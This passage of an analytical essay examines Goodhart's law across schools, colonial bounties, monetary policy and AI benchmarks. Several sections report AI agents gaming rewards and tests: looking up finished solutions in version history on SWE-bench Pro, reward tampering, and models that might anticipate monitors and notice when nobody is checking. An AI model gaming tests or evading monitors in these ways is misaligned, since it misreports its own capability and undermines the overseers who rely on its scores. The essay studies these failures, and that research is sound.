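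One of the five falls, in the insulin simulation, is less alarming than it looks. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's health risk, and the true reward fell only because Pan and colleagues based it on what treatment costs a patient who wants the cheapest option.

Different ways of adding power also had different effects. Larger networks did no harm with either Atari proxy, but longer training on Atari first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much like Gao's curve. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy hardly changed. If kinds of power differ this much within one set of simulations, it seems unlikely that a single scale could cover both them and teachers' bonuses.

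*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan's results to support the view that correct rewards will become harder to specify as programs get better at hacking them. Newer measurements don't show hacking rising steadily with capability. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested language models on programming problems and found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less, though they could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems.

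The largest swings appear in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,810 attempts that had passed various tests for AI agents. The paper counted a task in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, as exploited if any passing attempt used a deliberate shortcut that affected the grade. Usually the agent had looked up the finished solution in the project's version history.

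| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rise fits Pan's results, because the later models reached exploits that the earlier ones had not. On tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Fable 5 alone cheated on 25 and Opus 4.7 alone on one. The fall is harder to interpret. Little of it is explained by models failing tasks they no longer cheat on, which removes those tasks from the count. Fable 5 still cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not equalise the agents' access to version history or the internet. GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of 96 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

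Capability presumably didn't collapse between one release and the next, so capability alone can't determine how often a model cheats. It seems to widen the range of exploits a model could find, while the model's training and the set-up of the test affect whether it uses them. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of tasks and never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. Across the 21 games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

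The evaluator's capability also matters. Gao's larger reward models were harder to exploit, but a larger model may not be harder to exploit when the models also differ in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a weakness. The models ranked the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

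### Why people may stop

People don't necessarily cheat more when cheating pays better. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, asked 300 people to roll a die in private and paid them $1, $5, $20 or $50 if they reported a five. Honest people would report a five one time in six, so a higher share shows that some people lied, but not which ones. Lying did not increase with the payment.

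Another 300 people thought of a number before rolling and won if they said that the die had matched it. Nobody could possibly check. These people lied more overall, and they lied more when the prize was larger. Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that fear of exposure had held people back in the first version. In their model, a person lies when

$$X - C - \gamma f > 0,$$

where $X$ is the gain, $C$ is a fixed personal cost of lying, $f$ is the fear of exposure and $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to that fear. $C$ may reflect guilt, self-image or a dislike of breaking norms. The fear grows faster than the gain. Suppose $C$ is $3 and the fear costs someone the equivalent of $0.05X^2$ dollars. She lies for $5, but not for $1, $20 or $50. If exposure is impossible, she lies for all but the smallest prize.

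A single die roll for at most $50 is a poor model of a teacher's career, but teachers who cheat also risk exposure and break professional norms. Fatigue limits teachers' honest and dishonest effort.

Training has rough counterparts to some of these restraints. The penalty for moving away from the starting model resembles the effort a person has to make, but it applies to improvements as much as to exploits. A monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating resembles a fine. It restrains a model only after training has sampled and punished some cheating, unless the model can anticipate the monitor. A model that can do that may also work out when nobody is checking, like the people who only had to think of a number. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that scrutiny will become much harder for similar reasons once models understand their own situation.

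The personal cost of lying is harder to match with something in machine learning. A language model's earlier training may make it less likely to cheat, but each rewarded exploit makes the next one more probable, so further training can gradually undo that effect. Kajackaite and Gneezy's model treats the cost, $C$, as fixed, though in real people it may change. The growth in cheating that Martinelli and colleagues found could mean that students learned how to cheat, or that they stopped minding it.

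### An experiment that could settle it

None of the field studies from Chicago, India, Kenya or England traced an inverted U, in which the goal first rises and then falls as the incentive grows. The Indian trial came closest to testing a graded incentive, and its results only improved as the incentive grew. In the two-task model of teaching, net value does rise and then fall when both kinds of teaching are worth £3 an hour. But the value of the teaching itself rises throughout, from £24 to £36. Net value falls because of the cost of the teacher's effort, which a gold reward model's score doesn't include.

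A decisive study would randomly assign schools teacher bonuses of, say, 0, 1, 3, 10 or 30% of salary for five years. Every year, outsiders would give pupils a test that didn't affect bonuses and record how teachers spent their time. The exam that determined bonuses would keep the same style each year in half the schools and change style each year in the rest.

If distance is what matters, schools whose teaching has changed equally far in the same direction should do equally well on the unrewarded test, regardless of the size of the bonus or how many years the change took. Developers could run a similar test on models by varying the weight of the reward and the length of training separately. If bonus size still affected results among schools at equal distance, no single curve of goal against distance could describe even the schools. If it had no effect, researchers could compare the shape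 of the schools' curve with Gao's, but they would still have to estimate the constants from school data.

The largest bonuses would be the most informative but also the hardest to keep in place, because an authority that saw unrewarded scores falling would probably end the scheme. This may be one reason the field studies have no data from the far side of the curve, where unrewarded scores fall.

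## Do all the cases share one mechanism?

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared plague and offered money for dead rats. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying one cent for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because people had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Some residents also farmed rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

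John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with this story and make the fullest case for treating Goodhart effects as one phenomenon. They argue that governments, markets, brains, animals and AI systems all suffer from *proxy failure*, in which optimizing a proxy for a goal makes the proxy diverge from that goal. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 20 commentaries and a reply.

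### Four roles and three kinds of cause

In their scheme, a *regulator* pursues a *goal* by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a *proxy*. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. Neither role requires a mind. A market or a population of peahens choosing mates can be a regulator. John and colleagues ascribe a goal to a regulator without conscious aims because it behaves as if it had one. Agents can be entirely passive, but they must have more than one way of producing the proxy.

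Their argument has three main propositions:

- **A.** A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- **B.** Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- **C.** Proxy and goal diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains this pressure.

Proposition A rests on practical limits. Hanoi's officials couldn't keep a running count of the city's rats, and they couldn't have used such a count to decide whom to pay. No regulator can foresee everything agents might do. A regulator also has to choose between agents, and anyone who ranks options consistently is in effect giving each a single score.

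Proposition B requires two conditions. The feedback must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without a matching gain in the goal. A diagram in the article divides causes into three kinds. In Hanoi, sealing the drains would have served only the goal, killing a rat and handing in its tail served both goal and proxy, and cutting off a tail and letting the rat go raised only the proxy. Farming rats was worse because it directly harmed the goal, and John and colleagues note that the diagram would need an extra arrow to show this. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both, but the reward also draws agents towards actions that raise only the proxy.

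These conditions don't guarantee that the goal will suffer. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and three ways to spend them:

| Activity | Exam marks per hour | Competence per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas outside the syllabus | 0 | 2 |
| Teaching the syllabus | 2 | 2 |
| Drilling the usual question types | 3 | 0 |

Without a bonus, she spends four, five and one hours on these activities, which adds 13 marks and 18 points of competence. If a bonus makes her care only about marks, she drills for all ten hours and adds 30 marks and no competence. But if less predictable questions cut the gain from drilling to one mark an hour, the same bonus makes her teach the syllabus for all ten hours. She then adds 20 marks and 20 points of competence, more of both than without a bonus.

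Both versions have all three kinds of cause, as well as the feedback. The results differ because drilling is the easiest way to gain marks in only one of them. John and colleagues write that actions which raise only the proxy "often seem to be cheaper for agents". Their theory depends on this observation at least as much as on the two conditions.

### Who is the regulator of an AI system?

John and colleagues assign the four roles in about two dozen cases. The first three columns below follow their assignments, including one for *reward tampering*, in which an AI system interferes with how its reward is calculated. The last column applies their definitions to the chatbot from the first section.

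| Role | Hanoi | Early pregnancy | Reward tampering | Chatbot in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Mother | The AI system's architecture | The company |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Healthy offspring | Whatever the AI is meant to achieve | Helpful answers |
| Proxy | Tails delivered | Hormone signal | Objective function | Reward |
| Agents | Residents | Embryos | Possible outcomes | The language model |

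The agents respond to feedback in very different ways. Hanoi's residents worked out how to earn more. Selection favoured embryos that sent strong signals, without any planning by the embryos. John and colleagues propose that mothers' bodies originally responded to luteinizing hormone, and that embryos evolved a mimic of it, which later mutations made longer-lasting. Keegan and Patten offer another account. In the reward-tampering case, the possible outcomes do nothing, and the AI system picks among them.

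An AI system is therefore the regulator in one column and the agent in another. John and colleagues allow for this, because a regulator at one level can be an agent at a higher one, like a department manager in a company. But some of their predictions are specifically about regulators, so anyone applying the theory to AI has to decide which role the system plays.

They acknowledge that "the physical mechanisms vary from case to case" but claim that the cases are *functionally equivalent*. Following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, they regard behaviour as selection among actions and evolution as selection among traits. In both, consequences determine what becomes more common. They also call causal and adversarial Goodhart effects functionally equivalent, arguing that the two differ only in the mechanism that raises the proxy.

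So the "unifying mechanism" is a pattern of causes that different processes can produce. This is more useful than a shared description because an investigator can use it to look for easy actions that raise only the proxy. But it doesn't establish a shared causal process, since it doesn't explain how agents come to take those actions.

### Four objections

Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, objects that selecting actions is fundamentally different from selecting traits. A person can take a step that is useless in itself because of where it leads, but natural selection can't favour a trait for benefits that come only later. John and colleagues reply that they never meant to equate the two, and that functional equivalence is enough to explain why proxy failure occurs in both. They also wonder about intermediate cases, such as animal decision-making and the immune system.

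Their reply explains why both processes can go wrong, but Bartlett's distinction affects which exploits each can reach, as in the earlier example of an exploit that needed ten changes. Functional equivalence is no reason to expect the same exploits to appear in a school and a training run, or to appear equally soon.

Pernu, another commentator, thinks words like "goal" and "agent" are misleading in a theory meant to cover more than human conduct. Pernu would replace them with the language of adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering that studies controllers which adjust to changing conditions. The words matter because a failure for one system may be a success for another. Addictive drugs trigger dopamine, which John and colleagues describe as one of the brain's proxies for value. The addict's health suffers, but Pernu points out that "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's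 a success". Pernu proposes judging success from the standpoint of the larger system that contains the smaller one.

John and colleagues answer that a controller's target state is just a goal. They also give a case where Pernu's rule gives the wrong standpoint. A market that profits from addictive products contains its customers, but the customers' own goals should arguably come first. Both points are good, but they leave researchers without a rule for choosing whose goal counts.

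Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, shows that the choice of goal can determine whether a case counts as a proxy failure. If a peahen's goal is healthy offspring, a preference for huge tails is a proxy failure, because such tails make males easier prey. Nonacs says her true goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens. Sons with small tails would find few mates, so a father's large tail accurately predicts how many grandchildren she will have, and her preference for it is not a failure.

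Nonacs makes the same argument about opossums. One observer saw 18 newborns reach a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that the mother uses the race for teats as a test of quality, and that infants overinvest in strong forearms to win it. Nonacs replies that an infant gains nothing by winning a teat if it then dies before it can breed. Selection should therefore favour the best balance between forearm strength and other traits, which is also what the mother needs.

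John and colleagues say that proxy failure exists only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and they accept that one can always find a goal for which nothing has failed. They still think it useful to ask what losses the chosen proxy causes. For example, if predators on a neighbouring island caught every peacock with an above-average tail, the birds there would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average.

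This reply makes the theory hard to test on animals, because a biologist can choose the goal after seeing the result. The difficulty is smaller for schools and chatbots, because an education authority can write down what it wants pupils to know before it offers a bonus, and a company can define a helpful answer beforehand. Nonacs's objection therefore weakens the claim that proxy failure is universal more than it weakens the comparison between institutions and machine learning.

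José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, blames the goal instead of the proxy. He argues that no measure can capture justice or safety, and that institutions can last for centuries on the illusion that they are achieving such things. The French in Hanoi were trying to build an ideal France in the tropics, including sewers where rats thrived. He thinks counting dead rats failed because this larger project was impossible.

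John and colleagues agree that some goals, including that one, should be abandoned. But they point out that an imperfect measure can still bring people closer to an ideal they will never reach. Fernández-Dols's account also explains the rats in the sewers better than the rats on the farms, since nobody would have bred rats for their tails without the payment.

His own research raises a different problem for the theory. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, people could get undeserved money by misreporting a coin toss. He reports that participants misreported when they saw the instructions as arbitrarily imposed, but not when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. If so, people's sense of fairness affects how much they game a measure, and embryos have nothing comparable. In John and colleagues' scheme, this sense of fairness would count as one more constraint on the pressure.

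### Bad proxies and proxies that go bad

Some commentators offered cases in which a proxy had been poor from the start. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy is inadequate for reasons unrelated to optimization, from *closed* proxy failure, in which optimization makes the proxy worse. Their original theory covered only closed failure. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

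Whether a case is open or closed can be hard to tell. Higgins and colleagues, in another commentary, complain that psychologists often use tests without good evidence that the tests measure the intended trait. John and colleagues first class this as an open failure, because the psychologist's wish to understand the trait doesn't make the test inaccurate. They then reclassify it as closed by redefining the goal as communicating valid findings. On that reading, competition to publish favours simple scores over accurate ones.

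They also say that the range of commentaries confirms their main proposition. The extra examples show that researchers in many fields find the description useful, but they can't show that one process produces the cases, especially if a change of framing can move a case from one category to the other.

### What would count against the theory?

Proposition C is compatible with almost any result, because one can explain any divergence between proxy and goal by saying the pressure was too strong for whatever opposed it, and any lack of divergence by saying something counterbalanced the pressure. John and colleagues add that persistent failure may be a sign of slack in the opposing pressures, but this explains the persistence only after someone has observed it.

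A claim about a tendency can still be good science even if other forces can cancel that tendency. Gravity pulls on a book even when a table holds it up, and physicists can measure the pull and the table's resistance separately. To do the same for proxy failure, researchers would have to measure, before an incentive begins, how much effort agents need to raise the proxy by each route. In the teacher's case, the marks gained per hour of drilling and of teaching are enough to predict whether competence will rise or fall.

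Mathematical work on Goodhart's law makes sharper predictions without assuming a regulator or agents. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that their results about the tails of distributions matter for public policy and education as well as for algorithms. John and colleagues' definition requires only that the proxy diverge from the goal, so it covers both the benign outcome that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, in which the goal keeps improving, and the strong one, in which the goal collapses.

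*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the result to an agent's capability. Its main theorem is that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will do worse than one that acts with no information about the goal, unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, there is a proxy of any given size that lets it do better than the uninformed agent. John and colleagues' theory includes no such reversal, and they say it is unclear what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like.

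They do make some testable claims. One is that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide as the system becomes more causally complex, which they say "remains to be rigorously tested". A fair test would have to count the available routes before looking for failures. Researchers who plant loopholes in tasks for AI agents could do this by varying the number of loopholes while keeping the reward the same. If agents with twenty loopholes cheated no more than agents with one, that would be evidence against the claim.

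John and colleagues also propose a *proxy treadmill*, in which agents find an easier way to produce the proxy, the regulator demands more of it or adds new criteria, and the cycle repeats. When school grades inflate, for example, universities start to look at extracurricular activities. The theory predicts that proxies will become larger, more elaborate and less stable. But John and colleagues also list reasons why an uninformative proxy may survive unchanged, such as the effort of finding a better one, so a stable proxy wouldn't refute the theory.

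The ecologist Keith Harris suggests a way to make the treadmill more specific. A long tail is costly to grow, and this cost normally limits tail length. If the cost falls faster than males increase their investment, it no longer limits the tail, and even a costly signal will eventually inflate. Harris says nobody has yet modelled signals whose costs change this way. John and colleagues think his framework is worth developing.

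John and colleagues' most useful prediction for institutions is that proxies diverge less from the goal when the regulator is under selection. Suppose a sales department judges its staff by the number of calls they make, and they cut calls short to fit in more. Sales and profits fall, and the company must fix the measure or risk bankruptcy. They contrast this with a story, which they call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy, useless nails when it was rewarded for their number, and a single enormous nail when it was rewarded for their weight.

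Some of their own examples fit this prediction badly. Wells Fargo had competitors, yet its staff responded to sales incentives by opening accounts without customers' knowledge. John and colleagues could answer that markets need time to correct new kinds of gaming, but they don't say how much. Princeton University is a harder case, because competition between regulators, here the universities, helped to keep grades inflated. Princeton tried to halt grade inflation on its own, but no other university followed, students began to rank it lower, and it gave up the policy.

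The prediction therefore needs the extra condition that regulators which serve the goal better also do better in the competition. Researchers could test this version by comparing firms that pay the same bonus for sales, half where customers can easily leave after a bad purchase and half where they can't. Outsiders would ask customers which purchases they regretted. If regretted sales were just as common in both groups, the prediction would fail. John and colleagues report no test of this kind, and they describe their account of how higher-level selection works in biology as initial ideas that need much more research.

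For AI, the prediction depends on who the regulator is. If it is the company, competition for customers should reduce reward hacking that customers notice and dislike, such as code that doesn't work, but could increase flattery if customers enjoy it. If the regulator is the AI system itself, as in John and colleagues' table, developers do the selecting by discarding versions that exploit the score. That should reduce whatever hacking the developers can detect, including flattery that customers would have enjoyed.

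## Is Goodhart's law a real regularity or a selection of striking cases?

People who write about Goodhart's law usually hear of a measure because it failed. Suppose governments set 1,000 targets and 100 go badly wrong. If writers hear of half the failures and 1% of the rest, they will collect 50 failures and 9 successes, so 85% of the known cases will be failures. If 400 targets had gone wrong instead, the figure would be 97%. Readers of either collection would conclude that targets nearly always fail and could hardly guess that the true failure rates were 10% and 40%.

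The Hanoi rat bounty shows how selection can make a case famous. The historian Michael Vann published an article about it in 2003 and assumed that a few dozen colleagues had read it. In 2012 the producers of the economics programme Freakonomics phoned him because the story illustrated "perverse incentives", a concept he had never come across. They would have had no reason to phone him about a bounty that worked. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that economists and business journalists then began to cite the article.

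A sceptic can also complain that no result could count against the law. Strathern's sentence sets no deadline and doesn't define a good measure. A defender can therefore count any failed target as confirmation and explain away a successful one by saying that the proxy was unusually good, the pressure was too weak or the failure is still to come. A contributor to the discussion page for Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* takes the law to mean that every metric eventually becomes useless for decisions. On this reading, a metric will improve until it levels off, fail to improve, or get worse, and in each case a manager should replace it. That may be sensible advice about reviewing metrics, but no result could show the claim to be wrong because the three outcomes cover every possibility.

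Some of the evidence was not selected for its outcome. The researchers who ran the Indian bonus trial couldn't have known the result when they began, and they found little gaming. Kelman and Friedman studied every English hospital trust, not just the notorious ones. These studies suggest that targets don't always fail, though Chicago's altered answer sheets are strong evidence that some do. But nobody drew these cases at random from all the targets in use, so we can't use them to estimate how often targets fail.

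### Snakes and rats

The best-known illustration of Goodhart's law is the story that people in British Delhi bred cobras for a bounty. It is probably also the weakest. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and notes that little historical evidence supports it.

Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government records for the origin of the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty. Its *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* describes a real bounty in Madras, where officials paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Two months later the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because there were so many wild snakes to catch. In 1877 the government of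 Bombay argued that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding them", but cited no cases. Naturalists it consulted ten years later called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". The group found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

The group wants people to stop using the phrase "cobra effect", and missing records can't prove that nobody bred snakes. Still, a rumour that officials repeated isn't enough evidence to tell the story as fact.

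The same records contain less striking forms of gaming. The naturalists thought the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward for any venomous young. Friends of Snakes Society does not treat this as fraud. But many hatchlings would presumably have died anyway, so paying for them probably prevented fewer bites than paying for adults. In some earlier wildlife bounty schemes, officials falsified records or paid inflated claims, which is the kind of corruption Campbell described.

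The Hanoi story is better documented. In a French colonial archive, Vann found about a hundred forms listing the rats killed each day between April and July 1902. The count began in the hundreds, often reached 7,000 to 14,000, peaked above 20,000 and then fell to zero. Nothing in the file explained why. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he spent about six years piecing the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He learned of the tailless rats, the rat farms and a black market that brought in rats from across northern Vietnam.

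There is good evidence that people gamed the bounty, but much less for the surge in rats with which John and colleagues end the story. The daily figures count what people handed in, which is the proxy, and Vann gave neither interviewer an estimate of how many live rats the city had before or after the bounty. We know that the count was misleading, but without an audit measure we don't know whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats or fewer.

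### What broke down in 1972?

The breakdown in Goodhart's own example was real, but its cause is disputed. Hacche's Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to September 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money, predicted significantly too little money in eight of the ten quarters. The equation for M1, a narrow measure of money held mainly for payments, did so in only two. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

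Hacche blamed the reform of 1971, which ended both the main banks' agreement on interest rates and the limits on their lending. The banks then competed for large deposits, which made M3 more attractive to hold. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which banks issue in return for large deposits, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

On this account, deregulation broke the equation and targeting had little to do with it. The dates support that reading. According to Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), Britain published its first money target in July 1976, four years after the equation had failed and a year after Goodhart's joke. West Germany, the first country to publish a target, did so only in late 1974. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* that many countries' equations had already broken down by 1975, so published targets had had little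 time to cause the breakdowns. Hotson, who worked at the Bank during most of the targeting years, adds that the British targets never rested on a stable equation for M3, and that everyone involved knew from the start that no usable one existed.

Defenders of the law can reply that pressure "for control purposes" doesn't require a published target. *Chronology of events* records that the Bank's Governor announced, before the reform took effect, that the Bank had increasingly shifted its "emphasis towards the broader monetary aggregates". The Bank also removed the lending ceilings partly because it trusted the equation. But the pressure on M3 can't have been strong. The Chancellor had warned that quickly cutting money growth much below 3% a quarter, or nearly 13% a year, carried dangers. *The long road to 1981* stresses that the earlier limits on domestic credit, which Britain had promised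 the International Monetary Fund, were not a target for the money supply either.

Comparing M3 with M1 doesn't show whether targeting or deregulation was responsible, because either would be expected to make M3 break down first. M3 was the measure the Bank increasingly watched, but it was also the one the reform affected most, since M1 excluded most of the large deposits that banks were now competing for.

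Goodhart's stronger evidence was that, across countries, the measure the central bank had chosen was the one that broke down worst. Luck may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Goodhart says in *Goodhart's law* that each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, and a good record is partly luck. The optimizer's curse implies that the chosen measure should then prove less stable than its record suggested, even if the central bank never acts on it. Luck can't explain why a chosen measure would end up less stable than its rivals, but Goodhart was reporting an impression and gave no count of countries.

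Later work suggests that the relationship may not have collapsed. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated an equation for 1964 to 1985 that includes the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. The equation shows no sign of instability from the 1971 reform and forecasts the years from 1981 well. Perhaps economists had left out a variable, but they couldn't have included it in 1971, because data produced under the old rules couldn't show how people would behave under the new ones. The new accounts didn't exist yet, and Hacche had found no significant effect of deposit interest in the pre-reform data.

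The British case therefore supports Lucas better than it supports Strathern. A policy change altered behaviour, and an equation that had fitted well stopped working before the measure had become a target.

Hotson also recalls an equation that kept working, which he calls the most robust money equation the Bank had. It linked the demand for banknotes to consumer spending, and the Bank used it to tell its printing works how many notes to expect. Nobody was trying to control spending by controlling the supply of notes. One remembered example proves little. A proper test of the law would compare many relationships that officials use for control with many that they use only for prediction.

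### Do people react as much as Lucas feared?

If Lucas was right about how people respond to policy, economic equations should shift when policy does. Economists usually test this by taking a period in which policy clearly changed, such as when a central bank began to set interest rates differently, and checking whether an equation for spending or money demand changed at the same time. If the equation didn't change, the critique has no practical force in that case. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons found very little evidence that the critique has practical force.

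In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Glenn Rudebusch took models in which people form expectations about policy and changed the central bank's behaviour by about as much as it had changed in practice. This altered simple forecasting equations so little that an economist working with real data would have struggled to detect the difference.

One reply is that these tests can miss a real effect. In Lucas's spending example, suppose a new policy raises the lasting share of income variation from 50% to 55%. The estimated response of spending to income moves from 0.45 to 0.495. If economists measure that change with a standard error of 0.05, a conventional test will detect it about 15% of the time. If the lasting share rises to 90%, the estimate moves to 0.81 and the test will almost always detect the change. Studies of modest policy changes therefore provide little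 evidence about drastic ones, such as ending the British banks' agreement on interest rates.

The tests still support the sceptic against Goodhart's original claim that a regularity "will tend to collapse", because the effect is usually too small to detect. But they concern whole economies, in which nobody earns a bonus for changing the number, so they don't test Campbell's claim about police officers who have a personal reason to improve their figures.

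### A narrower law

Another way to defend the law is to narrow its scope. Davies argued in *goodhart as epistemologist* that it applies only to stand-ins for something officials can't observe. (He gives M0, the monetary base, as the measure that failed, but the Bank's research points to M3.) In a second essay, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he distinguishes intermediate measures from outputs, which people want for their own sake, and inputs, which they have to pay for, and he applies the law only to the intermediate measures. Goodhart advised on the New Zealand act of 1989 that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. Davies thinks a better name for "teaching to the test" would be "not testing the right thing".

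If this version is right, targets for outputs should last longer than targets for intermediate measures. A reader of the second essay objects that even the smallpox count includes only detected and reported cases, so officials can lower it by testing less. Inflation is also a constructed index, and the reader points out that it would be a poor target if the central bank compiled it.

Directness is therefore a matter of degree, but direct and intermediate targets still tend to fail in different ways. An intermediate target like M3 can fail even if everyone reports honestly, because its relation to the goal can change, whereas a count of smallpox cases becomes misleading only if the counting goes wrong. To test the prediction, someone has to classify each target before seeing how it turns out. Otherwise a defender of the prediction could say that any target that failed was never direct.

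In *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, the business writer Cedric Chin complains that the slogan describes a phenomenon without telling managers what to do about it. He prefers a narrower formulation that lists what people can do when they have to hit a number, such as improving the system or distorting it. With that list, a manager can at least ask which is easier for her staff.

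Chin's point doesn't make the law false, since a true description can have no practical use. But because the slogan doesn't specify when a measure will fail, managers can't use it to tell risky targets from safe ones, and researchers can't find a case that would refute it.

### Tests that wore out and tests that held up

Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, allow a fairer check of Goodhart's law because researchers can write a second version of the same test. For years researchers competed on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and kept the methods that scored best. Strathern's rule implies that the scores should have become worthless.

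In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and co-authors (2019) tested whether repeated use of the same test photographs had inflated programs' scores. They gathered new photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them. Scores fell, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. If reuse had inflated the old scores, later programs should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the results of more attempts on the same photographs. They didn't, so the new photographs were probably just harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and co-authors (2019) studied many public competitions on the website Kaggle. They compared scores on data that entrants could test against repeatedly with scores on data that the organisers held back until the end, and found little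 sign of overfitting.

This is partly because a large test set limits how much luck can raise the best score. A program that gets 80% of 10,000 questions right has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so picking the best of 1,000 equally good programs would inflate the winning score by only about 1.3 points. With 500 questions, the inflation would be 5.8 points. Real programs also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation further.

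ImageNet is a good counterexample to Strathern's sentence. It was a target for years and careers depended on it, but scores on it continued to show which programs were better at recognising that kind of photograph. The scores may have been a poorer guide to how well the programs would work in a hospital or on a road.

Other benchmarks have fared worse, including Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and co-authors, 2025) reports that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best result. Such a result is too high on average because of the optimizer's curse, and the companies had arranged to benefit from this.

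In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It found that some of the tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Both problems can occur without anyone gaming the benchmark. In SWE-bench Pro, however, Luo, Luu and colleagues found agents gaming the benchmark by looking up the finished solution in the project's version history.

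| Problem | Effect on the score | Does optimizing the score cause it? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Too low for correct work | No | Have experts check the tests |
| Contamination | Too high | Not necessarily, since training text may happen to contain the answers | Write new tasks after training ends |
| Publishing only the best result | Too high | Yes | Require every result |
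| Looking up the solution | Too high | Yes | Read the record of what the agent did |

These problems can hide one another. Suppose a fifth of the tasks reject every correct solution that differs from the official one. A model that solves 70% of all the tasks, but never with the official solution, will score only 56%. If contamination then lets it reproduce the official answers to half of the faulty tasks, its score rises to 66%. This is closer to the 70% it actually solves, so the benchmark looks more accurate than before. A score above 80%, however, exposes the contamination, because the model must have passed tests that ordinary correct work would fail.

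The contrast between ImageNet and the newer benchmarks fits the idea that gaming depends on how easy it is, but doesn't prove it. A program that labels photographs can only output a label, while a software agent can search the files around its task, so the agent has many more ways to raise its score without doing the work. But the newer benchmarks also have more money at stake, and people examined them because they suspected trouble. Roelofs and co-authors, who examined competitions in bulk, found much less trouble.

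### A version that could be wrong

Goodhart's law can be refuted only if its conditions are stated in advance. One candidate version applies to measures that tracked a goal before anyone was rewarded for them, and that people or systems can raise more easily in ways that don't serve the goal. Under this version, within five years of the reward's introduction, such a measure will rise further above an unrewarded audit measure than similar measures without a reward do.

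The claim would be false if rewarded and unrewarded measures diverged from their audits equally often. It would need revising if rewarded measures diverged just as often when there was no easy way to raise the measure alone, because something else would then be causing the divergence. Researchers would have to test separately whether the goal itself suffers, since the claim doesn't cover that.

Researchers should choose their cases when a measure is adopted, so that they don't collect only the famous failures. They could list every target that a country's laws, budgets and public contracts tied to money or penalties in a given year, then draw 100 at random. For comparison, they would draw 100 published statistics of similar kinds that carried no reward. A panel would read the rules for each measure and record any easy ways to game it before results came in. If the gap between the measure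 and the audit widened for half of the rewarded measures and 30% of the others, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

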